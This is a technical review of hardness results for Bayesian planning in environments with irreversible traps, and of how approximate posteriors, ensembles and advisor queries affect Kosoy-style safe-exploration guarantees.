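Safra and Tennenholtz (1994) had in effect settled the deterministic case in *On Planning while Learning*, long before Kosoy asked. They study an agent that sees its current state, has a list of possible transition rules, and must reach a goal whichever rule is true. In one example, a doctor treats a patient who has one of several listed injuries, and each treatment changes the patient's condition and reveals something about the injury. They prove that deciding whether some plan always succeeds is NP-hard.

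In their proof, unlike on the clause machine, the agent has to use what it learns. Each of the *n* variables has two hypotheses, "it is true" and "it is false", and only one of the 2*n* hypotheses describes the real world. The agent first sets each variable in turn. If a choice contradicts the real hypothesis, the agent goes straight to the goal. If it has not reached the goal after *n* choices, it knows that the real hypothesis is one of the *n* that agree with its choices. It then goes through the clauses one by one, picking one of the seven ways to make each clause true. A pick that contradicts the real hypothesis sends it into what they call a black hole. The agent can pass safely only by repeating its earlier choices, which works only if they satisfy every clause.

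Their theorem concerns guaranteed success, but it extends easily to Bayesian agents. Suppose all 2*n* hypotheses are equally likely and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 per step. If the puzzle has a solution, the best plan has a value of nearly 1. If it has none, every plan fails in at least one of the 2*n* worlds, so its value is at most 1 − 1/(2*n*). Telling the two cases apart again requires planning to within an error of order 1/N.

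Safra and Tennenholtz also found that although a good plan may be hard to come up with, it is always short and quick to check. An agent that takes more steps than there are states without learning anything must have revisited some state needlessly, and it can learn something new at most once per hypothesis. So with 100 states and 1,000 hypotheses, no plan needs more than 100,000 steps, and a computer can check a plan by running it in each of the 1,000 worlds. They suggest that a human designer propose plans and let the computer find the failures. That could work for a fixed medical protocol, but much less well for an agent that has to replan constantly.

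### Random worlds and worst cases

The short-plan argument fails when actions have random results, because a single world can then produce exponentially many histories. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study a situation close to the Bayesian agent's, with a listed set of environments, a known prior over them, and a state that the agent can see. Their agent wins or loses according to a logical condition on its whole infinite run. They show that if the transition probabilities are written in a simple enough form, an algorithm can approximate the best winning probability to any precision in polynomial memory, though it may still need exponential time.

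Bordais and Raskin call this a tractable class, which is fair by the standards of their field. In a general partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state and the hidden part can keep changing, so the agent may become less certain over time. An agent whose only uncertainty is about which world it is in never becomes less certain on average. Its problem is a special case of a POMDP, so hardness proofs for general POMDPs don't automatically apply, and the proof by Safra and Tennenholtz is needed.

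Brice and Chatterjee (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when an adversary picks the environment. This makes it as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete, and so no harder than 3-SAT, if the world is deterministic. Randomness therefore seems to add to the difficulty.

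*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a construction close to the clause machine, with one deterministic transition rule per clause, but scores a policy by its worst result over the clauses. Coming within 0.5γ³ of the best policy's score on the 0-to-1 scale is then NP-hard. At γ = 0.99, that is an error of 0.485. An agent that wants a guarantee for every hypothesis therefore faces a larger gap than one that averages over them.

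Short tasks can be intractable too. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, considers an agent that repeats a three-step task while an opponent changes both the rewards and the transitions. Making average regret vanish is NP-hard in this setting. Brown measures regret against policies that depend only on the current state and step, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning to learn.

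All of these are worst-case results. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) point out that, despite their proofs, fast algorithms may do very well on many particular problems, though nobody can guarantee that they always will. They conclude that experiments may be the most suitable way to judge an approximate planner. This advice is uncomfortable for an agent near traps, because the planner may fail on the instance that matters.

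### Checking whether a prior is safe to learn

Some priors with traps are learnable, because the agent can study its world in predictably safe ways until it knows enough. It would help to know in advance whether a prior is learnable, but Kosoy states that deciding this is also NP-hard, and the clause machine shows why.

Under any single hypothesis the best policy is worth almost 1, since every clause is easy to satisfy alone. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, an agent that follows it has vanishing regret in every world, so the prior is learnable. If none does, any agent loses at least 1/*m* in at least one world, however far ahead it plans. Deciding whether the prior is learnable is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. The original two-button machine works like the smallest unsolvable puzzle, which has one variable and the two clauses "x" and "not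 x".

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proves a related result about an agent that someone may recall at any time. A policy is safe if it keeps the agent's chance of getting back at or above a required level. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard for any positive required chance. Here the belief covers every setting of *k* yes-or-no unknowns, so it represents 2ᵏ worlds. If the worlds were listed explicitly, a computer could check each one for a way back. A practical agent would need compact beliefs like this one, but in this case they make even deciding whether a safe policy exists hard.

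Kosoy concludes that researchers should look for particular kinds of learnable prior that a computer can recognise quickly. Her proposed expanding safety envelope is an attempt at one.

### What an advisor changes

Delegation makes the clause machine easy. Suppose there are three variables and all eight clauses on them, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the best plan without an advisor is worth 7/8. Suppose also that an advisor knows the secret clause and flips a coin at each station, unless one choice would make the clause impossible to satisfy, in which case it makes the other choice.

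Kosoy's agent can set x₁ and x₂ alone, because x₃ can still satisfy every clause. Three times out of four, this is enough to reach the reward. Otherwise two clauses remain, and they require opposite values of x₃. Whichever value the agent proposes, the advisor would never choose it under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates and the advisor presses the right button. The agent reaches the reward in all eight worlds and delegates 0.25 times on average.

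The same thing happens with a thousand variables. The agent loops over the listed clauses at each station and asks at most once per station. Unless it drops the true clause, which is unlikely, it reaches the reward even when no single assignment satisfies all the clauses. It doesn't have to search for the best assignment, because the advisor knows the secret clause. This is how Kosoy's algorithm can be weakly feasible even though Bayes-optimal planning with traps is not. A sane advisor makes the prior learnable, and an agent whose regret vanishes is close to Bayes-optimal even if it hasn't computed the Bayes-optimal plan.

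Planning becomes hard again if the agent must account for a large loss of reward from each query. None of the works above treats this case, but a short argument using the clause machine covers it. Suppose each query loses the agent a fraction *p* of the total reward it could ever earn, with *p* between 0 and 1.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the best plan uses it, never asks, and is worth almost 1. If no assignment satisfies more than about 7/8 of the clauses, then however the agent plays, at least about 1/8 of them are still open when it first asks, so it incurs the penalty with probability at least about 1/8. An agent that never asks fails with at least that probability. Either way, the agent's value is at most about 1 − *p*/8. Håstad's theorem implies that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so no efficient planner can guarantee an error much below *p*/8 unless P = NP.

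The unavoidable error depends heavily on *p*. If the horizon is 10,000 steps and each query loses 2,000 steps' worth of reward, *p* is 0.2 and the error is about 0.025. If each query loses ten steps' worth, the error is about 0.0001, which is negligible. If the loss per query stays fixed as the horizon grows, *p* approaches zero, and Kosoy's theorem covers this case. For a practical agent, then, planning queries optimally is hard mainly when each query loses a large share of the total reward. When that share is small, the agent can ask a few more times than necessary, lose little reward, and avoid the need to plan well.

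### Fast algorithms and where their guarantees stop

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) gives a simple algorithm and proves that, with high probability, it performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the guarantee does not cover those early steps. On the clause machine, *n* steps are enough to lose everything, and once the agent is in the trap, any policy is as good as the Bayes-optimal one. The theorem is useful where the agent can recover from its early actions.

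Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, look for a measure of how hard a particular planning problem is. (BAMDP is short for Bayes-adaptive MDP.) Their information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain to know which listed world it is in, whatever policy it has followed. From then on it can use the optimal policy for that world, so it has to plan over beliefs only up to the information horizon. Suppose a task lasts H steps, the information horizon is I, and there are N hypotheses, S states, A actions and X combinations of state and belief. The planning work then falls from the order of

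X · A · S · N · H

to the order of

N · S · A · (X · I + S · (H − I))

For a task of 10,000 steps with an information horizon of 10, the part of the work that involves beliefs shrinks a thousandfold.

The original two-button machine has a very short information horizon, because the first press removes all the agent's uncertainty. On the machine where *b* brings an upgrade or a breakdown, the information horizon is infinite, because an agent that keeps pressing *a* never finds out which. The definition covers every policy, including foolish ones, so a single uninformative policy makes the horizon infinite. Safe actions that teach the agent nothing are common in environments with traps.

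A short information horizon doesn't make planning easy either. If we changed the clause machine so that both the reward state and the trap displayed the secret clause, all uncertainty would end within *n* presses. But the agent would still have to choose its assignment beforehand, which is just as hard. The remaining difficulty comes from X, because different presses rule out different clauses, so the number of beliefs the agent might reach can double at each station.

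Arumugam and Singh reduce X by rounding the agent's belief to the nearest point on a grid. If every belief lies within δ of a grid point, the value lost from the first step onwards is at most

4δ · (H − 1) · H²

For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, keeping this loss below 1 requires δ of about 1 in 4 million. The grid then has about two million points for two hypotheses and more than two trillion for three. The bound is probably loose, but it gives no practical guarantee when there are many hypotheses. They also warn that rounding too coarsely can make the agent's beliefs converge too early on the wrong world, which can be fatal near a trap. Their planner also needs the information horizon as an input, which they concede a designer will seldom know.

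*Computational-Statistical Gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) considers a single deterministic MDP with a vast number of states. Its optimal values are a weighted sum of a modest number of known features. Earlier work had shown that an agent needs only a modest amount of data to learn to act well in such a world. The paper proves that the agent can't do so in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for puzzles like 3-SAT. This hardness doesn't come from traps or from a list of worlds.

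In their construction, each state is a complete assignment of truth values. The agent sees a false clause and flips one of the clause's three variables. At least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to the solution, but it can't tell which. Realistically, it sees a reward only if it reaches the solution. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) later strengthened the result to an exponential lower bound for three actions.

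An agent in Kane and colleagues' setting can query any state any number of times, so no mistake is permanent. The result therefore doesn't show that delegation is hard when the hypotheses are a list of small MDPs. It is relevant, however, to Kosoy's requirement that the agent have an optimal policy for every hypothesis. If the hypotheses are large worlds with compact descriptions, computing even one of those policies may be infeasible, and an advisor who only steers the agent away from traps doesn't shorten that computation.

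### Does deep learning already have a workable prior?

Hardness proofs concern the worst possible prior, and the real world may be easier. Kosoy has argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret for some natural prior, because otherwise it would not count as reasonable. She includes deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions. On this view, researchers do not yet know how to describe the prior or how fast the regret shrinks. As a possible starting point, she cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that a three-layer network can learn, through training, anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express.

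Kane and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning generalises surprisingly well in enormous state spaces. If the only possible priors were the ones used in hardness proofs, programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, should not work. Real tasks evidently have some property that makes them easier than planning problems that encode 3-SAT.

But AlphaZero could lose any number of games and start again, and so could OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 over 180 days on 128,000 processors. The work on three-layer networks concerns learning from fixed data, where the learner takes no actions. This evidence suggests that a good prior exists over worlds in which mistakes are reversible. In those worlds, posterior sampling already does well when the list is short.

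Kosoy's claim needs an extra assumption when there are traps. If a prior gives the *a*-world and the *b*-world of the two-button machine at least 10% probability each, then any agent without an advisor has an average regret of at least 0.1γ, which doesn't vanish. So if a learner's regret vanishes for its natural prior, either that prior already puts nearly all its probability on one button being safe, or the learner had help. The claim can therefore be true of deep learning near traps only if the network starts out with information about the traps, and the argument includes no source for that information.

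Kosoy has suggested that some optimism in the prior is both necessary and justified. An agent that finds it plausible that raising its left arm will send it to hell will never raise that arm, and so will never learn otherwise. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not know enough to rule out a disaster, but they had few other ways to make progress, and the experiments went well. She adds that this is no reason to stop worrying about existential risks. Jessica Taylor, who debated the point with her, did not find a well-fitting prior mysterious, since evolution tries many simple priors and keeps the ones that work. That may explain why animals fear heights, but it gives little reason to expect their priors to fit a danger that none of their ancestors met, and selection cannot improve the prior of a lineage that a trap has wiped out.

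What counts as "natural" also matters. Kosoy points out that whether a prior contains a trap depends on how we divide it into hypotheses. If we merge the *a*-world and the *b*-world into one hypothesis in which a hidden coin decides which button is safe, no policy can do better than chance, so an agent that breaks the machine half the time has no regret. If we merge the clause machine's hypotheses in the same way, the Bayes-optimal agent has zero regret by definition, but its plan is just as hard to compute. With a coarse enough prior, an agent can therefore have vanishing regret and still cause frequent disasters.

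Even if a deep network has a suitable prior, Kosoy's delegating agent could not use it directly, because the safety check needs an explicit list of hypotheses and the network's prior is only implicit in how it generalises. The designer would have to extract hypotheses from the prior, for example by training several networks and treating each as one hypothesis.

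## Proofs about approximate posteriors and small ensembles

Using a few trained networks in place of a full list of hypotheses gives an approximate posterior, and Kosoy's proof doesn't account for the resulting error. Most proofs about such errors concern bandits, a much simpler kind of problem with no states. At each step the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and gets a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. A bad choice loses a little reward on that step but has no later consequences. An approximation that fails on a bandit is therefore unlikely to work near a trap, and an agent using one that succeeds may still break the two-button machine.

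### How a small error causes a lasting loss

Researchers usually measure regret in a bandit as the total reward lost over all T steps. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step tends to zero, and linear if the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step. Thompson sampling from the exact posterior has regret of order √T under standard assumptions. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that regret can fail to be sublinear if the agent samples from an approximation whose error never exceeds a fixed limit, however small that limit is.

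They measure the error by the α-divergence. If the exact posterior P has density p and the approximation Q has density q, this is

D_α(P, Q) = [1 − ∫ p(x)^α · q(x)^(1−α) dx] / [α(1 − α)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and α determines which disagreements count most. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P, Q), which is the average of ln(p/q) under the exact posterior. It is infinite if the approximation rules out a hypothesis that has positive probability under the posterior. As α approaches 0, it becomes KL(Q, P), the average of ln(q/p) under the approximation. A hypothesis the approximation rules out adds nothing to this average, so ruling out an unlikely one barely raises the divergence. Variational inference, a popular method that looks for the best fit within a family of simple distributions, usually minimises KL(Q,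 P).

Phan and colleagues illustrate both kinds of mistake with a two-armed bandit. Rewards average 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent starts out wrongly expecting 0.1 from arm 1 and 0.9 from arm 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. One approximation multiplies the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, which gives KL(P, Q) of about 2. Another multiplies them by 0.3, which gives KL(Q, P) of about 1.5. In 1,000 simulations of 100 steps, both approximations had more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

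Once the agent has played arm 2 often enough to know that it pays about 0.5, exact Thompson sampling still tries arm 1 on roughly one step in five and soon discovers that arm 1 is better. With the narrow approximation, the agent tries arm 1 only about once in 260 steps, so in most runs of 100 steps it never discovers this. With the wide approximation, it discovers this quickly but still chooses arm 2 too often.

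Two theorems turn these mistakes into linear regret. Suppose arm 1 is really the better of two arms, and the prior gives arm 2 some chance of being better. Then for any α > 0 and any limit ε > 0, there are approximations Qₜ with

D_α(Pₜ, Qₜ) < ε at every step t

that choose arm 2 with at least a fixed probability at every step. The construction moves a little probability from "arm 1 is better" to "arm 2 is better". For α = 1, an error limit of ε lets the approximation choose the worse arm with probability 1 − e^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 9.5% of steps. If the arms differ by 0.1, the agent loses about 9,500 units of reward over a million steps, even if the exact posterior has long since settled the question.

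For any α < 1, the opposite failure is possible. For some priors and approximations, the agent never plays the better arm even though the error stays below ε at every step. This requires a prior under which playing arm 2 reveals nothing about which arm is better. Suppose the prior gives "arm 2 is better" a probability of 95%, and the approximation drops the other 5%. The error KL(Q, P) is then ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051. The agent plays arm 2 and learns nothing about arm 1, so its posterior and the error never change. Exact Thompson sampling would have tried arm 1 about once in the first 20 steps.

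These are worst cases, built by an adversary who knows which arm is better. Phan and colleagues point out that an approximate method can still do well, but their result means that a small divergence alone does not prove that it will.

### Controlling the error in both directions

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, bounded both KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P). These bounds leave the adversary much less freedom, because the approximation can neither nearly rule out outcomes that are likely under the posterior nor give much probability to outcomes that the posterior nearly rules out. Their agent uses a high quantile of each arm's approximate distribution as an optimistic estimate and plays the arm with the highest estimate, rather than sampling from the approximation. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, they proved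 that the regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) later proved the corresponding result for Thompson sampling. In a linear bandit, a list of d numbers describes each action, and the average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. If two α-divergences stay below ε, one with α above 1 and the other with α below 0, Thompson sampling keeps the regret rate already known for the exact posterior, d^(3/2) · √T up to logarithmic factors. If only one of the divergences is bounded, regret can again be linear.

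The error ε doesn't have to be small. As the data accumulate, the exact posterior concentrates around the truth, and any approximation that stays within a finite distance of it in both directions must concentrate there too. A large error instead increases the constants in the regret bound. The proof requires some minimum share of draws to be optimistic, meaning they overestimate what the agent can earn. For a Gaussian posterior, this share is at least about 16%. With an error of 1 at α = 2, the guaranteed share falls to about 0.8%, which makes the main term of the bound roughly 19 times larger.

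Two-sided control helps an agent near a trap because the approximation can't give zero probability to any hypothesis with positive posterior probability. It can still greatly reduce a hypothesis's probability. If KL(P, Q) is at most 0.1, a hypothesis with a true probability of 5% can have an approximate probability as low as 0.27%, and Kosoy's agent with a cut-off of 1% would then delete it.

### Random exploration and forced delegation

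Phan and colleagues also show how to fix approximations that explore too little. At step t, the agent plays an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ, and otherwise draws from the approximation. They prove that regret becomes sublinear for any α ≤ 0 and any finite error limit if pₜ tends to zero while the sum of all the pₜ is infinite, as with pₜ = 1/t.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Daniel Russo that the posterior probability of the best arm tends to 1 if the agent keeps playing every arm. If the approximation kept giving a fixed probability to a worse arm, KL(Q, P) would grow without limit, so an approximation with bounded error must also concentrate on the best arm. The random steps become so rare that their share of all steps tends to zero. In simulations, this repair reduced the regret of the narrow approximation in the two-armed example. It also helped a variational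 method and a small ensemble on a bandit with 50 arms. It did not help the wide approximation, which already explores too much.

In a world with traps, the repair fails because random actions can do permanent damage. Suppose the agent already knows which button of the two-button machine is safe, but presses a random button at step t with probability 1/t. If the machine is still running, the agent breaks it at that step with probability 1/(2t). The chance that the machine still runs after T steps is about 1/√(πT), which is 5.6% after 100 steps and 0.56% after 10,000.

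If the exploration rate falls faster, destruction is no longer certain, but the proof no longer holds. At a rate of 1/t², the agent is expected to make only about 1.6 random presses in total, and the machine has a 36% chance of surviving them all. If the probabilities of playing some arm at each step have a finite sum, however, Russo's result implies that the posterior never becomes certain that this arm is not the best. Under blind exploration, the infinite sum that guarantees learning therefore also guarantees that the machine is eventually destroyed.

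An alternative is forced delegation, in which the agent asks the advisor with probability pₜ instead of acting at random. Phan and colleagues do not consider advisors, so the rest of this paragraph is analysis, not a proved result. The forced steps are safe because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If pₜ = 1/t, the expected number of forced queries in T steps is about ln T + 0.58, or 14 in a million steps and 21 in a billion. This number grows extremely slowly but without limit, whereas the number of queries in Kosoy's theorem is bounded.

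Russo's result does not carry over directly, because the advisor will not try every action and the agent has to learn from what the advisor avoids. Delegating at a rate of 1/t may also be much too slow. On the machine where button *b* brings either an upgrade or a breakdown, the agent needed 44 answers to cut the odds on "upgrade" a hundredfold. At 1/t, collecting them would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps. At 10/t, with certain delegation on the first ten steps, it would take about 300 steps, and the agent would make about 125 queries in a million steps.

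The larger problem is that the agent can still do damage between forced queries. Suppose it first meets the original two-button machine at step 1,000. At a rate of 1/t, the chance that a forced query falls on that step is 0.1%, and even at 10/t it is only 1%. Otherwise the agent relies on its approximate posterior, and if that has lost the true hypothesis, the agent may break the machine before the next query. Kosoy's safety check makes the agent query when danger arises, whereas a fixed schedule sets the timing of queries without regard to danger.

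Forced delegation is still useful as an audit. If the advisor takes an action that every remaining hypothesis rules out, the designer learns that the approximation has dropped the true hypothesis. The audit works only if it reveals this error before the agent has to act on the approximation.

### How many members an ensemble needs

An ensemble approximates the posterior with a fixed number of models. In ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy introduced in 2017, the agent picks one model at random at each step and takes the action that is best under that model. The method needs only ordinary model training, so it can be used with neural networks, for which nobody can compute an exact posterior.

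In a linear bandit, each ensemble member estimates the unknown weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate towards a chosen starting point. Each member has its own random starting point and adds its own random noise to each reward before learning from it. The members differ widely when there are few data, then converge as data accumulate and the noise averages out.

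However, the ensemble members are not independent draws from the posterior. Their noise affects which actions the agent takes, and those actions determine the data on which all the members train. This feedback has made the method hard to analyse. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) lists the original 2017 proof as incorrect. Some later proofs needed more members than steps, or a number of members that grows with the number of actions, which may be infinite.

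Janz and colleagues proved that on the order of d · ln n members are enough for a run of n steps in d dimensions, whatever the number of actions. The regret is then of order d^(3/2) · √n up to logarithmic factors, the same as for Thompson sampling. With ten dimensions and a million steps, d · ln n is about 138, but the theorem requires at least 2,000 · d · ln(n/δ) members for its guarantee to hold with probability 1 − 4δ. For δ = 0.01, this is about 370,000 members. The theorem therefore gives a rate at which to grow the ensemble as the problem gets larger, but the proved number is impractical even for a small problem.

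The proof shows that, with high probability, at every step and in every direction (a particular combination of the d unknown weights), at least a tenth of the members are optimistic. If too few members overestimate the reward in some direction, the agent may never try the actions that would correct its estimate. The logarithm of n appears because enough members must be optimistic in every direction throughout the run.

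Optimism is useful in a bandit but dangerous near a trap. If a tenth of the ensemble members predict that button *b* is an upgrade, the agent proposes *b* on about a tenth of its steps. If *b* actually breaks the machine, a safety check would have to stop every one of those proposals.

An ensemble can also fail because it has too few members. Janz and colleagues prove this for an agent that may choose any action of length at most 1 in d-dimensional space. If the ensemble has d/2 or fewer members, there is a linear bandit on which, with probability at least one half, the regret after n steps is at least n/4 for every n.

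In the proof, the agent's first action points in the direction of one member's starting point, because no data have arrived to change the members' estimates. The reward gives information only about that direction. Each later estimate is a combination of the starting points and the past actions, so it stays in the space that the starting points span. With 100 dimensions and 50 members, at least 50 dimensions remain unexplored however long the agent learns. If half of the squared length of the true weight vector lies in the unexplored part, the agent can earn at most about 71% of the best possible reward.

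This failure matters for any agent that asks its advisor when its models disagree. For an action at right angles to the explored space, every member predicts a reward of exactly zero. Because these predictions are identical, an agent relying on disagreement would not ask, even though it has no data in that direction.

Later in 2026, Hwang and Oh's *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* narrowed the gap between the number of members that suffices and the number that is necessary. Their agent keeps all the data, but it replaces the members' old noise with new noise whenever the data have changed substantially since the last refresh, so the proof has to control the ensemble only between refreshes. About d · ln d + d · ln ln T members are then enough, up to a constant factor and a small term for the failure probability. In an experiment with 30 dimensions and 10,000 steps, Hwang and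 Oh set the ensemble sizes using the formulas without the large constants from the proofs. The refreshed ensemble had 178 members and the older method's had 553, with similar regret.

Another way to get more models from a small ensemble is to mix its members. In *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the agent keeps one central estimate and about d · ln T random deviations from it. Before each action, it combines all the deviations with fresh random weights, so it can draw an unlimited number of different models. For linear bandits, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the variance of these draws stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the exact posterior in every direction and at every step. Regret then matches the known rates for Thompson sampling. The theorem does not cover their neural-network version.

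Even with this guarantee, an error that changes only the constant in a regret bound can make a rare danger look five times less likely than it is. Suppose an action is fatal if some unknown quantity lies far below its expected value, and the exact posterior gives this a probability of 5%. If the approximate posterior has half the correct variance, it gives a probability of 1%, and if it has one and a half times the correct variance, it gives about 9%.

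### Posterior sampling beyond bandits

Proofs for full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state, have generally required simple posteriors. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu, 2024) extends these proofs to a much wider class, including some posteriors with several peaks. The method draws a model by Langevin sampling, which starts from some setting of the model's parameters and takes many small steps towards settings with higher posterior probability, adding random noise to each step. If the posterior has no severe bottlenecks between its regions, the final setting is close to a true posterior draw. The agent then follows the best policy for this model for one episode, a fixed number of steps before the world resets.

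Jorge and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors, in either direction, is at most ε in an episode, the approximation adds regret of at most the order of √ε times the largest possible loss in that episode. If the error stays constant, the bound on total regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. They therefore reduce the permitted error in proportion to 1/l, where l is the number of the episode. Ignoring constants, the extra loss over 10,000 episodes is then about 200 episodes' worth of reward, and the regret keeps the same rate as with the exact posterior. One-sided control is enough here because the error shrinks, whereas the bandit theorems allow a constant error but require two-sided control.

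An episode may contain a state from which the agent cannot recover before the episode ends, but the restart undoes the damage, so the theorem covers a machine that someone repairs every evening. Jorge and colleagues list an earlier result by Karbasi and colleagues for a world that never restarts, but it assumes a finite span, which bounds how much total reward the agent can lose by starting in a worse state. This assumption excludes the two-button machine, because an agent that breaks the machine loses 1 per step forever.

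A world with traps would require a much more accurate approximation. An approximation with KL error ε can change the probability of any event by up to √(ε/2). If ε is 1/l, this could raise the chance of a fatal draw in episode l by about 0.7/√l, and the sum of these increases over all episodes is infinite. To keep the sum finite, the error has to shrink faster than 1/l², for example as 1/l³. This accuracy would require many sampling steps, because the number in the method's guarantee includes a term inversely proportional to the permitted error. Even then, the approximation would only preserve existing safety, and exact posterior sampling without a safety check already enters traps.

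Langevin sampling is also poorly suited to the check itself. Jorge and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each observation's probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Their most general result about which posteriors qualify also assumes a limit on how strongly one observation can favour one model over another. The exact zeros in Kosoy's advisor models break both assumptions. The logarithm of zero is infinite, and if one hypothesis rules out an observation that another allows, the observation favours the second infinitely strongly. Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers would disable the check.

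A posterior divided between "*a* is safe" and "*b* is safe" could be difficult for another reason. If settings between the two regions are very improbable, a sampler that starts in one region may take a very long time to reach the other. Until it does, the same button is safe in every draw.

None of the proofs discussed here combines an approximate posterior with irreversible traps, and none includes an advisor. But they show which errors to look for when an approximation replaces the explicit list.

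### An ensemble in the safety check

Suppose an agent replaces Kosoy's list with an ensemble of *m* independent draws from the exact posterior. This is more favourable than a real ensemble, whose members share data and are only approximately correct. The agent acts alone if the advisor might take the proposed action under every hypothesis in the ensemble. If a danger hypothesis, under which the advisor would never take that action, has posterior probability *p*, the ensemble omits it with probability (1 − *p*)^m.

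| Probability of the danger hypothesis | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 100 draws | Missed by 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With the explicit list, Kosoy's agent delegates in all of these cases unless the probability has fallen below the cut-off. Missing a false hypothesis does no harm and saves a query. With ten draws and a danger of 5%, the chance that the danger is real and the ensemble misses it is about 3%. If the agent faces 50 separate decisions like this, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is about 78%. With 100 draws instead of ten, the chance of at least one fatal mistake over the 50 decisions falls to about 1.5%.

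Unnecessary doubt causes a different problem, because the agent keeps delegating when it no longer needs to. Suppose the approximation keeps giving 1% to a danger hypothesis that the exact posterior has rejected, and the agent draws ten new ensemble members at each step. On about 9.6% of steps, at least one member is the danger hypothesis, and the agent delegates. Over a million steps, it delegates about 96,000 times, and the rate never falls. The agent still avoids traps, but the number of delegations is no longer bounded, and the reward on those steps is only as good as the advisor's choices.

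An approximate posterior affects Kosoy's four conditions in different ways. It directly threatens the requirement that the true hypothesis stay on the list. A small ensemble may never contain that hypothesis, and a variational method can drop it while increasing its own measure of error by only 0.051. Wrong probabilities also undermine the limit on the risk that the cut-off deletes the true hypothesis. If the approximation gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.27% when the exact posterior gives it 5%, the agent deletes it and underestimates the risk of error by a factor of about 19.

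The condition about exact zeros depends only on the hypotheses themselves, so changing their probabilities doesn't affect it, but changing the models can, as when a neural network removes the zeros. Averaging the ensemble members' predictions also causes harm. If nine members assign probability 1 to the advisor pressing *a* and one assigns 0, the average is 90%, and the agent would go ahead. The agent has to check each member separately and delegate if any of them assigns *a* probability zero.

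An approximation can make the agent query the advisor far more often, though it can't change how sane the advisor is. If each query carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the advisor makes a fatal mistake, 14 queries carry a total risk of about 0.14%, while 96,000 queries make disaster almost certain. The agent's extra doubt adds queries without adding danger only if the advisor never enters a trap.

The remaining condition, an optimal policy for every hypothesis, becomes easier to meet. An ensemble of 100 members requires plans for 100 MDPs instead of a million, though each may still be too large to solve exactly.

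Kosoy's proof also suggests that the proposals can be approximated more crudely than the check. Only the check protects the agent from traps, so as long as it includes the true hypothesis, a badly drawn proposal leads only to lost reward or an extra query. A designer could therefore draw proposals from a small ensemble and use a larger, more cautious set of hypotheses for the check. The check ignores how probable each surviving hypothesis is, so this set need not be a random sample from the posterior. If the designer knows of twenty possible dangers, they could deliberately include a hypothesis for each. If those dangers are independent and each has a 5% probability, 100 random draws would have an 11% chance of missing at least one. Covering dangers the designer has not thought of would still depend on random draws.

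## Proved query rules that need no posterior

Kosoy's agent asks the advisor when its hypotheses disagree, so its safety is limited by the hypotheses it considers. An agent can instead decide when to ask by comparing its current state with states in which the advisor has already answered. Plaut and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) prove that this can work without resets, even if some mistakes are permanent and there are infinitely many states.

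### Asking in unfamiliar states

A state here is a list of *n* numbers, such as positions or sensor readings, so any two states have a distance between them. In the background the agent runs an ordinary learner, the default learner, which tries to predict what the advisor would do. The agent also keeps a memory of the unfamiliar states in which it has asked, along with the advisor's answers. It then repeats these steps:

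1. Get a proposed action from the default learner.
2. Search the memory for the nearest state in which the advisor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold *r*, or the memory contains no such state, ask the advisor, take the advisor's action, and store both the state and the action.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, whether or not the state is familiar, ask what the advisor would do and use the answer to train the default learner.

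The random questions in step 5 protect the agent only indirectly, by improving later proposals. In a familiar state, the agent takes the proposed action whatever the advisor answers.

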